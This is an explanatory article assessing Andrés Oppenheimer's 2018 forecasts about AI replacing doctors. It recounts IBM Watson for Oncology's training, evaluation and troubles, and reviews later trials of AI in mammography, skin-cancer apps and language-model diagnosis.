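# Andrés Oppenheimer on AI in medicine and the future of doctors

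## What the 2018 book forecast for doctors and health workers

Andrés Oppenheimer is an Argentine-born journalist who writes a syndicated foreign-affairs column for the Miami Herald and hosts an interview programme on CNN en Español. He shared a Pulitzer Prize in 1987 as part of the Herald team that uncovered the Iran-Contra affair. In 2018 the publisher Debate released his book on automation and jobs, *¡Sálvese quien pueda!* (roughly, "Every man for himself!"). Vintage published an English edition, *The Robots Are Coming!*, translated by Ezra E. Fitz, in April 2019. Most chapters cover a single line of work, such as journalism, banking, law or teaching. Chapter 6, on doctors, is titled "¡Cúrese quien pueda!" (roughly, "Cure yourself if you can!") in Spanish, a play on the book's title, and "They're Coming for Doctors!" in English.

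In the prologue to the English edition of *The Robots Are Coming!*, Oppenheimer (2019) says he travelled to centres of innovation in the United States, Europe, Asia, Israel and Latin America, interviewed well-known people in technology and business, "and then drew my own conclusions". Much of chapter 6 therefore consists of other people's predictions. Oppenheimer endorses some, tones down others, and in a few places goes further than the person he has just quoted.

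### The Oxford study

Oppenheimer's inquiry began with a University of Oxford study, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated how susceptible 702 occupations were to computerisation and concluded that about 47% of US employment was at risk. Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 of the occupations by hand as computerisable (1) or not (0). They then trained a statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, on those examples and used it to estimate each occupation's probability of being computerisable from the features of the job. Osborne's slides list features such as how much finger dexterity or persuasion the work requires, and give 2030 as the horizon of the prediction.

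A probability of this kind concerns what computers could take over, not how many people employers will dismiss. Oppenheimer blurs this distinction. He opens his prologue with 47% of jobs "at risk of being replaced", but some pages later he writes that the Oxford researchers predict the same 47% "will disappear in the near future".

For health care the study makes odd reading beside a chapter called "They're Coming for Doctors!" These are some of the estimates in the appendix to *The Future of Employment*:

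| Occupation | Estimated probability of computerisation |
|---|---|
| Physicians and surgeons | 0.42% |
| Registered nurses | 0.9% |
| Pharmacists | 1.2% |
| Radiologic technologists and technicians | 23% |
| Home health aides | 39% |
| Personal care aides | 74% |
| Medical secretaries | 81% |
| Medical transcriptionists | 89% |
| Medical records technicians | 91% |
| Pharmacy technicians | 92% |

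Physicians and surgeons rank as the fifteenth safest from automation among the 702 occupations. The exposed jobs in medicine are medical-records and pharmacy-counter jobs, which chapter 6 barely covers.

Oppenheimer uses the study in the chapter, but only for mental health. He claims in a heading that psychiatrists and psychologists have nothing to fear, then writes that their risk is below 1% and that they are among the five safest occupations on the list. The risk figure is correct, but the only mental-health occupation in the top five is mental-health social workers, in fourth place. The two highest-ranked entries for psychologists are seventeenth and twenty-fourth, just behind physicians. According to his own source, then, the group he presents as the exception is no safer than the doctors he presents as threatened.

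The 0.42% probability for doctors is also weak evidence that they are safe, though it is certainly no evidence that they are in danger. Physicians were among the 70 examples the researchers marked by hand, and they were given a 0. The model's result could differ from the researchers' mark, as it did for waiters, who also began with a 0 but ended at 94%. The American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* lists mismatches of this sort as a reason to distrust the method. For doctors, the model's result stayed close to the researchers' own judgement.

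### Khosla's 80%

A job can be safe while most of the work in it changes hands. Task automation means that machines do part of an occupation's work; job loss means that fewer people have the occupation. Oppenheimer draws this line himself when he comes to Vinod Khosla, the investor and co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, who wrote in December 2012 that technology would replace 80% of what doctors do. This does not mean, Oppenheimer explains, that 80% of doctors will lose their jobs. It means that machines will take over the routine: check-ups, tests, diagnosis, prescribing, programmes to change patients' habits, and the gathering of data. (That is a good deal to call routine.)

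Khosla argues, as Oppenheimer retells it, that most doctors could not read the latest 5,000 research articles on heart disease or remember the more than 10,000 diseases that people can have, and that most of what the average doctor knows dates from medical school. The case also includes a Johns Hopkins estimate that wrong diagnoses kill 40,500 people a year in US hospitals. Patients are unreliable too, because they forget symptoms or are ashamed to admit that a bad marriage keeps them awake, whereas a watch can record their sleep without relying on their account. A typical person over 70 has at least seven illnesses and sees a specialist for each, but the specialists do not talk to one another. A computer holding all the records could check whether the treatments clash. The doctor would then be free to support patients psychologically and help them understand the computer's findings.

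Oppenheimer takes the 80% figure from Khosla but applies it to tasks rather than jobs, which is a milder view than Khosla's own. Oppenheimer quotes him as expecting that "with the passage of time, we will need fewer doctors". In a separate essay, *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?*, Khosla goes further and calls "a world mostly without doctors (at least average ones)" more likely than not. He doubts that it will take more than 10 to 15 years for a descendant of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to give him a far more accurate opinion than the average physician does. He expects the best 10 or 20% of doctors to stay on for at least two decades, to handle the hardest cases and improve the software.

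If machines took over 80% of doctors' work and people wanted no more care than before, the number of doctors could stay the same only if they spent four-fifths of their hours on something else. Oppenheimer suggests advice and encouragement, but he doesn't estimate how much of that patients would want or say who would pay for it.

### Diagnosis at home

Oppenheimer is most categorical about diagnosis. He writes, in the present tense, that no doctor can outdo computers at it. His main example is Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, which he describes as already in use for diagnosis at several US hospitals. He expects assistants such as Siri and Amazon's Alexa to give way soon to specialised versions that can answer all our medical questions in conversation, as a doctor would. The chapter's boldest forecast, which is Oppenheimer's own, is that a household device will combine all these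 applications and be able to diagnose and treat most of our illnesses. He expects it "at any moment", perhaps by the time the reader reaches the page.

The details come from Oppenheimer's January 2017 interview with Daniel Kraft, a Stanford-trained physician and inventor who directs the medicine programme at Singularity University, a Silicon Valley institution that focuses on fast-moving technologies. Kraft arrived wearing a fitness band, a smart watch and a ring that tracked his sleep. He then took more devices out of a box: a plaster that continuously records the heart's electrical activity, a urine test that a phone can read from a photograph, and a portable diagnostic device modelled on the "tricorder" of *Star Trek*, for which the X Prize Foundation had offered a prize of 10 million dollars.

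Kraft's central idea is that medicine is moving from "episodic and reactive" to "constant and proactive". Today a patient has a blood test every six months or sees a doctor once something hurts. Kraft expects sensors on the body, and later inside it, to send readings to the doctor's office all day. Software, rather than staff, would sort the readings, learn what is normal for each person and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. Kraft said that his own watch, scales, blood-pressure cuff and glucose monitor had been sending data to his doctor at Stanford for about a year. Doctors would prescribe apps alongside drugs, and an app might adjust the dose to the patient's symptoms. Hospitals would come to resemble Formula One pit stops, where patients come for a quick repair and leave.

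Oppenheimer objected that his wife had given him several of these watches, and each had ended up in a drawer after a few weeks. Kraft answered that habits are hard to change, that small changes add up over the years, and that the data will be more useful once they are collected in one place. This may all be true, but it does not show that people will keep wearing the watches. Kraft also described "shockables", sensors that give the wearer a mild electric shock for lighting a cigarette or taking a second chocolate. Oppenheimer thought people would choose a gentler signal, perhaps from a chip under the skin.

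The chapter's best-supported forecast is about telemedicine (care at a distance by video, telephone, message or home sensor), because it was already happening. Kraft expected general practitioners to do much of their work by video, and thought the tools would help most in places such as the Brazilian Amazon or rural Argentina, where the nearest city may be 150 kilometres away. Within months, in 2018, Oppenheimer's insurer Aetna offered him round-the-clock consultations by phone or video through Teladoc, for much less than the price of an office visit.

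Patients who test themselves may be frightened by the results. Vivek Wadhwa, a Silicon Valley forecaster whom Oppenheimer often consults, expects doctors to become "a filter" that interprets the information and presents it kindly. He gives the example of someone who despairs after a genetic test shows a predisposition to a disease, although the causes are more complicated and often include things the person can control.

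### Robots in the operating room

The chapter opens in Caesarea, Israel, at the offices of Mazor Robotics. Its founder, Moshe Shoham, directs the robotics laboratory at the Technion, Israel's institute of technology. Oppenheimer reports that Mazor's spine-surgery robot, Renaissance, had already carried out more than 25,000 operations in over 150 US hospitals. "Carried out" overstates the robot's role, since a surgeon directs such a machine.

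He had gone there because of ViRob, a much smaller device from another of Shoham's companies, Microbot Medical. It was a titanium robot, one millimetre across and up to four millimetres long, which a doctor would steer through the body by remote control. The idea grew out of a project for robots that find leaks and clear dirt in city water pipes. Menashe Zaaroor, a neurosurgeon in Haifa, heard about the project and asked why Shoham did not build a miniature version. Patients with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, need repeated operations because their drainage tubes clog up.

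The micro-robot was to be used first in those tubes and in the urethra. Shoham told Oppenheimer in December 2016 that animal tests were nearly complete and that the product could reach the public in 2020 or 2021. Cleaning plaque out of arteries was to follow in "a near future", along with biopsies and the release of cancer drugs directly at a tumour. The 2020 or 2021 date applies to the first, modest use, but a reader who remembers only the heading, which promises a micro-robot that will unblock the arteries, could easily think it applies to the arteries.

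Shoham laughed when Oppenheimer asked whether his robots would replace surgeons. Journalists had been writing that headline about his spine robot for 17 years. He said robots would change the kind of work surgeons do. The surgeon would have to program the robot and would need a lot of experience in programming and engineering. Oppenheimer adds a reservation that Shoham did not express, writing that surgeons will direct the robots "at least in the short term", until artificial intelligence develops further.

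Kraft's view of surgery was closer to Shoham's than the layout of the chapter suggests. Oppenheimer announces in the heading above it that robotic surgeons will soon be autonomous. But Kraft told him that robots would do parts of operations on their own in the next few years, that wide use of fully autonomous ones "will take many years", and that he did not expect a robot to replace the surgeon. Oppenheimer also includes critics who attribute the spread of surgical robots to marketing by private hospitals. Kraft conceded that marketing was one of several causes, but called the trend unstoppable.

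### The forecasts, one by one

The table below lists the main predictions from chapter 6 and the epilogue, who made each one, and the date, if there was one. "Chopra" is Deepak Chopra, the physician and advocate of alternative medicine, whom Oppenheimer expected to be a sceptic when he interviewed him.

| Field | Forecast | Made by | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home diagnosis | One household device diagnoses and treats most illnesses | Oppenheimer | "at any moment" |
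| Virtual assistants | Specialised versions answer all medical questions | Oppenheimer | "soon" |
| General practice | The occupation has a bright future, with many visits by video | Kraft | none |
| Dermatology | Phones sort harmless spots from dangerous ones; dermatologists see only patients who need care | Kraft | none |
| Radiology | Software examines the images and passes on the serious cases; there may be fewer radiologists | Kraft | none |
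| Pathology | Machines do most routine studies of tissue | Oppenheimer | "with time" |
| Cardiology | More prevention; software measures narrowed vessels from a scan and spares patients an invasive test | Kraft | none |
| Surgery | Robots do parts of operations on their own | Kraft | "in the next few years" |
| Surgery | The share of operations with robots rises from 15% to 35% | US surgeons, in a survey | 2021 |
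| Micro-robots | ViRob reaches patients | Shoham | 2020 or 2021 |
| Micro-robots | General use | Kraft | about ten years, so about 2027 |
| Prescribing | Doctors send patients to a virtual-reality session in place of a drug | Chopra | five years, so about 2023 |
| Mental health | Machines help psychiatrists and psychologists but do not replace them | Oppenheimer, Kraft | none |
| Care of older people | Demand for human carers and companions grows | Oppenheimer | the 2020s |

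Surgery is the only medical specialty whose forecasts include a date. For the others, the closest is Oppenheimer's phrase "with time," which he uses about pathology. Only one row contains a prediction that an occupation will shrink, and Kraft hedged it by saying the change "could mean" fewer radiologists. He was clear that dermatologists would keep their jobs, but they would spend their days treating patients instead of telling them that a mark on the skin is normal.

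Chopra made the most extreme forecast, saying that doctors as we know them "will be an extinct species" and would have to evolve into a new profession, although he also saw a role for someone who holds the patient's hand. Oppenheimer allows that Chopra may be exaggerating a little but comes close to agreeing. He concludes that intelligent machines will replace several medical specialties and that others, such as data analysis, genetics and robotic engineering, will take their place. Apart from Chopra, nobody he interviewed for the chapter had said that a whole specialty would disappear. Oppenheimer expects that doctors will still exist, mainly to monitor data from patients' sensors, interpret diagnoses, help patients choose among the treatments that machines recommend, and keep their spirits up, but that those who fail to adapt will become irrelevant.

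Drawing on Kraft, Oppenheimer tells students that medicine will attract people from many fields and that future doctors should get used to working with data analysts, scientists and engineers. Some will also want to train in computing, genetics or robotics. Those who choose robotics could run surgical robots or design machines that help paralysed people walk.

Oppenheimer barely mentions nurses and carers in chapter 6, but his epilogue puts "health assistants" first in a list of ten areas of future work. The group includes nurses, psychologists, nutritionists, masseurs, physical trainers, and medical advisers who will explain computers' diagnoses. It also includes some new occupations: specialists who run surgical robots, engineers who print skin from a patient's own cells, and pharmacists who oversee the robotic manufacture of personalised drugs. He expects the strongest demand in the care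 of older people, because the number of people over 65 will grow by 300 million between 2014 and 2030 and machines will be slow to offer warmth. He suggests that one of the most common jobs of the future may be walking and talking with the elderly as a paid companion, booked by the hour through an app.

In their Oxford study, Frey and Osborne estimated the probability of automation at 74% for personal care aides, 39% for home health aides and less than half of one per cent for physicians. Oppenheimer drew his alarm from their study but nearly reversed its ranking for health care, with doctors under threat and carers secure. He may be right about carers, but he does not tell his readers that his forecast contradicts the study's estimates.

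### How reviewers and doctors took it

Reviewers in the United States disagreed more about Oppenheimer's optimism than about the technology. Publishers Weekly called *The Robots Are Coming!* (2018) "breezy, superficial" and complained that he passes over reasons to doubt his hopeful ending and gets facts wrong. Its examples come from trucking, online courses and film, not medicine. The New York Journal of Books reviewer found the book's account of the problem credible and its interviews informative, but saw little evidence for the "rosy suppositions" of the last chapter and noted that Oppenheimer had interviewed few workers.

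That last remark fits chapter 6 well. Shoham was developing the micro-robot he described, Khosla invests in health technology, and Kraft invents medical products. The chapter quotes no nurses and no practising radiologists or dermatologists. People who build a technology know a lot about what it can do, but they are less able to judge how fast hospitals will buy it, and they have good reason to be hopeful.

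The Kirkus Reviews reviewer was warmer about *The Robots Are Coming!*, writing that Oppenheimer "expertly gauges the pros and cons" and mentioning the artery-cleaning micro-robots among the things experts excitedly foresee.

In Peru, a general surgeon who teaches at a provincial university repeated the forecasts to a medical audience without most of the caution. He wrote an editorial in the university's journal about the future of doctors in the age of robots. His three references were Oppenheimer's book, Khosla's article on the 80% and a news report about surgical robots, and Oppenheimer also cites the last two. The surgeon told his colleagues that dermatologists and radiologists, despite their experience, could not match the information a computer draws on, and that Watson's diagnoses were almost infallible. He recommended that practising doctors keep an open mind and learn enough about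 mathematics and algorithms to write programs.

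## IBM Watson in hospitals, 2011 to 2022

In February 2011 Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* The Rheumatologist recounts that it won more money than both of them combined. IBM chose health care as Watson's first field after the show, and headline writers immediately called it "Dr. Watson". Wachter (2015) writes in *David and Goliath*, a chapter of his book *The Digital Doctor*, that IBM's own people avoided that story because it sounded cocky.

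Oppenheimer was less careful. He writes that a doctor can compare a patient with 300 or 3,000 similar ones, and a computer with hundreds of millions. If Watson's analysis shows that 300 million patients did better on one pill than on another, he argues, its "diagnosis" will be much safer than a human doctor's. His example describes a choice of treatment, not a diagnosis, and 300 million is nearly the population of the United States. He adds that Watson follows patients through their treatment and learns from their results.

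Oppenheimer also repeats IBM's figure that Watson could read up to 60 million pages of text a second, though reading speed doesn't show whether its advice is good. He takes the figure from *The Robot Will See You Now*, a 2013 magazine article reposted by the website Metanexus. Both of the chapter's notes on Watson cite this article, which appeared about a year before IBM began selling Watson as a cancer adviser.

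Oppenheimer then writes in the Spanish text that Watson is always learning, just as it gradually learned to beat the world champions at chess and Go. Watson did not win those matches. Deep Blue, an earlier IBM computer, beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champions. The error matters because Oppenheimer uses these victories as his example of how Watson learns.

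### How Watson for Oncology worked

Watson for Oncology went furthest of the Watson products in hospitals. Reporters from STAT, a medical news site, examined it in September 2017 in *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, which Scientific American republished. They interviewed dozens of doctors, IBM executives and AI experts, and sat in on a training session.

Watson for Oncology ranked possible treatments for patients whom doctors had already diagnosed with cancer. Some hospitals connected it to their electronic records, from which it could extract text for a clinician to check. Others typed in the patients' details. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering them and then clicked a button marked "Ask Watson". The program listed its top recommendation in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red,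 with journal articles and other background alongside. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

Watson's ranking came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, who decided what patient information the program needed and what it should recommend. The literature search only supplied supporting material, though a user could easily suppose that Watson had drawn its advice from the articles.

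STAT's reporters watched a session on bladder cancer, in which five IBM engineers sat across from three oncologists, specialists in surgery, radiation and drugs. They had to choose a colour for each treatment option when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder at that stage seldom cured anyone. Another option was more chemotherapy together with radiation. The radiation specialist pointed out that nobody had a randomised trial to support every decision, but they still made a choice. In later sessions the team would feed in cases of real Sloan Kettering patients to reinforce the training by repetition.

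From those cases the program learned which treatment the hospital's doctors preferred, but not whether patients survived or lived longer than similar patients. Oppenheimer's claim that Watson learns from results was therefore wrong about the product cancer doctors were using.

Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that vast experience is the next best thing to randomised trials, and that doctors who rarely see a given cancer should benefit from it. That is a fair defence of using the system as an expert handbook, but it does not support an IBM sales representative's claim to customers that the system could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care.

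Keeping the handbook current was slow work. After nearly six years, the doctors and engineers had covered seven types of cancer. Mark Kris, Sloan Kettering's lead trainer, recalled that one conference presentation had changed the treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer worldwide within a week, and said that Watson could not change that quickly. Khosla's case for computers begins with doctors' inability to keep up with the literature, but Watson for Oncology relied on doctors to do exactly that.

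Watson also could not explain its recommendations. Taewoo Kang, a breast-cancer surgeon in South Korea, sometimes entered the details of a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes and got back a recommendation for a taxane, a chemotherapy drug that doctors normally reserve for cancers that have. The supporting study was about patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes. Kang could not tell whether there was a reason for the recommendation or it was a mistake.

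### The MD Anderson project

IBM's most expensive public failure came from a separate project. In October 2013, IBM and the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced the Oncology Expert Advisor, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. It was to apply Watson to the records of lung-cancer and leukaemia patients so that clinicians could offer advice and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017).

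The hospital stopped the work late in 2016, after more than three years, with no usable product. University auditors put the cost at $62.1 million. *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (The Cancer Letter, February 2017) reports that the auditors also found the hospital had skirted the university's purchasing rules. A news report on MacSurfer adds that the project's leader, Lynda Chin, had arranged most of the agreements with IBM and the consultancy PwC without competitive bidding. These findings about purchasing do not explain why the system failed to work.

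Chin gave STAT her own explanation. Her team had spent many hours trying to get Watson to handle the acronyms, errors and shorthand in medical records. Getting a machine to understand a patient's record, she said, had proved "a lot harder than anyone thought". They then had to work out how to test Watson for safety and fit it into the working day. She called the shortage of patients a showstopper. Watson had no network of hospitals supplying it with cases, and even 10,000 people with lung cancer, she said, "is still not a very big number".

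IBM replied that Chin's work was separate from Watson for Oncology, which Sloan Kettering specialists had validated before its release. The two products were separate, but Sloan Kettering's doctors had avoided Chin's data problem only by supplying the answers themselves.

### What agreement with doctors can show

By September 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, only two of them in the United States. IBM had not run a clinical trial of the system. Most of the public research measured concordance, the share of cases in which Watson's recommendation matched that of a panel of doctors. Concordance was as high as 96% for some cancers, but it was only about 33% at one Danish hospital, which decided not to buy the system.

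The best-known study of this kind comes from Manipal Hospitals in India. S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues, including IBM employees, published it in *Annals of Oncology* in 2018. In 2016 they ran 638 breast cancer cases through Watson. The hospital's tumour board, a panel of specialists, had chosen treatments for these cases between 2014 and 2016. Where Watson's answer differed from the board's, the board reviewed the case again without seeing Watson's answer, to allow for newer drugs and guidelines. In 93% of cases, the board's choice was either Watson's recommendation or one of the options it listed for consideration.

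The design favours a high rate of agreement. Counting both green and orange options as matches makes a match more likely. Only the disagreements were reviewed, so a case could change from a mismatch to a match but not the reverse.

Even a perfect score would have shown only that Watson could reproduce the board's decisions. If Watson had been right about a patient and the board wrong, the case would have counted against Watson. A low score is just as hard to interpret. Leif Jensen, who directs the Copenhagen centre that includes the oncology department, thought Watson relied too heavily on American studies, so the 33% may reflect differences between American and Danish practice more than errors by either side.

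Even so, Somashekhar saw a practical benefit. The 20 doctors on his board typically studied their cases for a week and discussed them for an hour, and for every case they discussed, they could not get to five others. A program that gave the same answer in seconds might help those other patients. Testing this would require comparing how patients fared with and without the program.

Andrew Norden, who was a deputy health chief at IBM until August 2017, rejected the idea that the company should have run a trial before selling the product. He said nobody had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes for paratroopers. The comparison is poor because anyone can see what happens without a parachute, whereas the three oncologists at the bladder-cancer session could not tell from the evidence which treatment was better.

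### The internal documents and the sale

On 25 July 2018, STAT reported on slides that Norden had presented at IBM in June and July 2017, according to Healthcare Dive. The slides contained "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", which IBM's medical specialists and customers had found while the company was promoting the product around the world, according to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*.

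According to the slides, Watson's training was to blame. *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, explains that IBM's engineers and Sloan Kettering's doctors had used a few hypothetical patients instead of real ones, and the opinions of a few specialists instead of guidelines. A doctor at the Jupiter hospital had described the product to IBM with an obscenity. When STAT's reporters visited the hospital that June, a colleague was telling patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation".

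IBM maintained that Watson's recommendations drew on data from real patients. It said the system now covered 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals were using it, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). The company also said it had "supported care for more than 84,000 patients", a figure that Best Practice AI's *IBM Health's Watson for Oncology is criticised* takes from the news site Gizmodo. These figures describe sales and use and don't show whether the advice was safe. The news summaries differ slightly on harm. Healthcare Dive reports that no patients died because of the advice, while Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, writes that none were harmed.

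In 2017 IBM had 7,000 people in its Watson Health division and expected health care to become a $200 billion market. In January 2022 it agreed to sell the division's data and analytics business to the private-equity firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative that summer. The sale included data collections that IBM had acquired with Truven, which it bought in 2016 for $2.6 billion to gain access to the records of 100 million patients. IBM had therefore owned something close to the mass of cases that Oppenheimer imagined, but the recommendations in Watson for Oncology did not come from those records.

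### What Oppenheimer could have known

The Spanish edition came out in August 2018, and its latest interview dates from 1 June. The report on the internal slides came too late for that edition, but nine months before the English one. The Spanish chapter mentions neither the MD Anderson audit, which had been public for well over a year, nor STAT's first investigation, which had been public for most of a year. Oppenheimer did correct other parts of the book as news came in. For example, a note to his chapter on restaurants records that an automated chain had closed five of its seven branches in October 2017.

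That same month Khosla, whose 80% estimate is central to the chapter, dismissed Watson in Xconomy's interview *Vinod Khosla on A.I., Health, and the Future of Working (or Not)*. "Watson is not A.I., it's statistics," he said. He thought IBM had the scientists to do real AI but chose to package Watson and "market it for what it wasn't". Winning a quiz or a chess match took computing power, but Go has too many possible positions for that approach, so AlphaGo needed something more like intuition about patterns.

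Khosla was not neutral, since his firm had invested in Zebra Medical Vision, AliveCor and Ginger.io, which were selling automated radiology, cardiology and mental-health services. He also wrongly thought that IBM had written Watson for Deep Blue. His criticism fits the quiz-playing Watson better than the cancer product, in which doctors set the recommendations by hand. More statistics from patients' outcomes would have brought that product closer to what IBM advertised.

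He still believed that doctors could be replaced. "There's no reason an oncologist should be a human being," he said in the same interview, and he wanted to build an artificial one. Oppenheimer could have reported all this and kept his forecast, but he could not have used Watson as proof that it was already coming true.

### Which faults were Watson's own

IBM chose to sell one hospital's preferences worldwide, and its marketing hid this. Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, told STAT that "the sheer amount of data" removed any bias. IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. The head of a New Jersey hospital group that used a version of the product believed it drew on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best. Oppenheimer also misunderstood what IBM was selling. Another company could avoid these faults by training on results from many hospitals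 and publishing trials.

Anyone building a diagnostic AI that learns from patient records would face Chin's difficulties. Large language models have since made the shorthand in those records easier to read, but there are still too few comparable patients. For example, sorting 10,000 people with lung cancer by five features, such as stage or earlier treatment, with four possible values each, would produce 1,024 groups with an average of about ten people.

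Adding patients helps with this, but it doesn't make Oppenheimer's comparison of two pills reliable, because doctors don't prescribe at random. If they give the gentler pill to frailer patients, those patients may do worse because they were frailer to begin with, and even 300 million records would not remove that error. A program has to account for the reasons behind each prescription, which the records often omit, or learn from trials that assign treatments at random.

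Watson's advice also often fit poorly with medical practice in other countries. Doctors in Taiwan often give lower doses than American doctors do, to limit side effects. In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. IBM let hospitals add local practices to the system, but doctors at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok saw little point in getting back the guidance they had just entered.

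The adapted version was most useful at UB Songdo, a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists. Nan Chen, who ran the Watson programme at Bumrungrad, said doctors at UB Songdo followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Their patients may well have got better care than generalists alone could have given them. But if the program made one of its unsafe recommendations, the hospital had no oncologist to catch it.

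## Diagnosis by AI after Watson, up to 2026

Watson for Oncology could at best match the cancer specialists who had chosen its answers. Two later kinds of diagnostic AI (software that names or ranks likely diseases) learn differently and can in principle outperform the doctors who use them.

One kind of diagnostic AI analyzes medical images. Developers give a neural network many thousands of scans, each labeled with what the patient turned out to have. The network scores each scan, and a training procedure adjusts its internal settings whenever the score does not match the label, until the network also scores new scans well. If the labels come from biopsies rather than from the doctor who first read the scan, the network can detect signs that the doctor missed. But each network does only one job, so a program for mammograms cannot detect pneumonia.

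The other kind is the large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text and answers in ordinary language. It can take in a patient's full history, ask follow-up questions, suggest tests and revise its diagnosis when the results arrive. Newer "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

Oppenheimer wrote in 2018 that no doctor can outdo computers at diagnosis. Concordance studies like Watson's could not test that claim, because they measured how often the computer agreed with doctors. Researchers now compare both doctors' and computers' answers with the final diagnosis, and occasionally with how the patients fared.

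### Breast scans and skin photographs

The cardiologist Eric Topol thinks AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far is more accurate reading of medical images, because randomised trials have confirmed it. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026), he expects relief from paperwork to come next.

The largest of these trials is MASAI, in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest.

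Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* on 31 January 2026. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are breast cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. These tumours were missed at screening or grew quickly afterwards. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates. The clinical reference service epocrates gives the specificity, which is the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared.

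| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading and without raising more false alarms, according to the trial's earlier publications, cited by Kohli (2026) in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*.

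The headline claim about interval cancers is weaker. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* credits AI with reducing later diagnoses by 12%, but the difference is 11 women out of 175, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that AI support was no worse than double reading, and they succeeded. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, highlights the same 12% and a 27% drop in aggressive interval cancers. The 27% figure, reported in Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI reduced interval cancers by 12% in landmark trial*, is based on even fewer women.

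In the table, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards, so most of the extra tumours would probably not have been diagnosed before the next round. Some of those women were diagnosed earlier than they would otherwise have been. Others may have been treated for a tumour that would never have harmed them, and two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish the two groups.

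MASAI is hard to use as support for Oppenheimer's claim because it compared radiologists who had the software with radiologists who didn't, and had no group in which software read alone. The Lancet paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (2026), recommends considering AI-supported screening for clinical practice. This supports automating much of the second reading, but doesn't show that hospitals would then employ fewer radiologists.

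Skin cancer has been harder to diagnose, at least by phone. Daniel Kraft had told Oppenheimer that phones would distinguish harmless spots from dangerous ones. In 2020 Karoline Freeman and colleagues reviewed nine studies of six skin-cancer apps in the *BMJ*. The best-studied app, SkinVision, detected 80% of cancerous or precancerous spots and correctly cleared 78% of the others. If 30 of 1,000 users had a dangerous spot, the app would miss six of them and give false alarms to about 213 others. These figures may overstate the app's accuracy, because clinicians had often chosen the spots and taken the photographs.

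Doctors also have little to go on when they diagnose from a photograph. Matthew Groh and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 that dermatologists named the right disease from a single image only 38% of the time, and general practitioners 19%. Suggestions from an AI system raised both groups' accuracy by more than a third, but also widened the gap between general practitioners' results on light and dark skin. A dermatologist in a clinic can touch the skin, look at the rest of the body and take a biopsy, so outperforming dermatologists on photographs doesn't show that an AI system would outperform them in a clinic.

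### Language models on difficult cases

In October 2026 *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator). The system has a language model play a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. It was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

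Microsoft's researchers had described the method a year earlier in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. A person or an AI sees a short summary and must request every further fact from a separate language model that has the full case. Each test adds its price to a running total. Software then compares the final diagnosis with the published one. This imitates practice much better than an exam question, which supplies all the relevant facts at once and leaves no need to decide what to ask.

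MAI-DxO got 83% of these cases right. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without them, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On more typical cases from the records of a US emergency department, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

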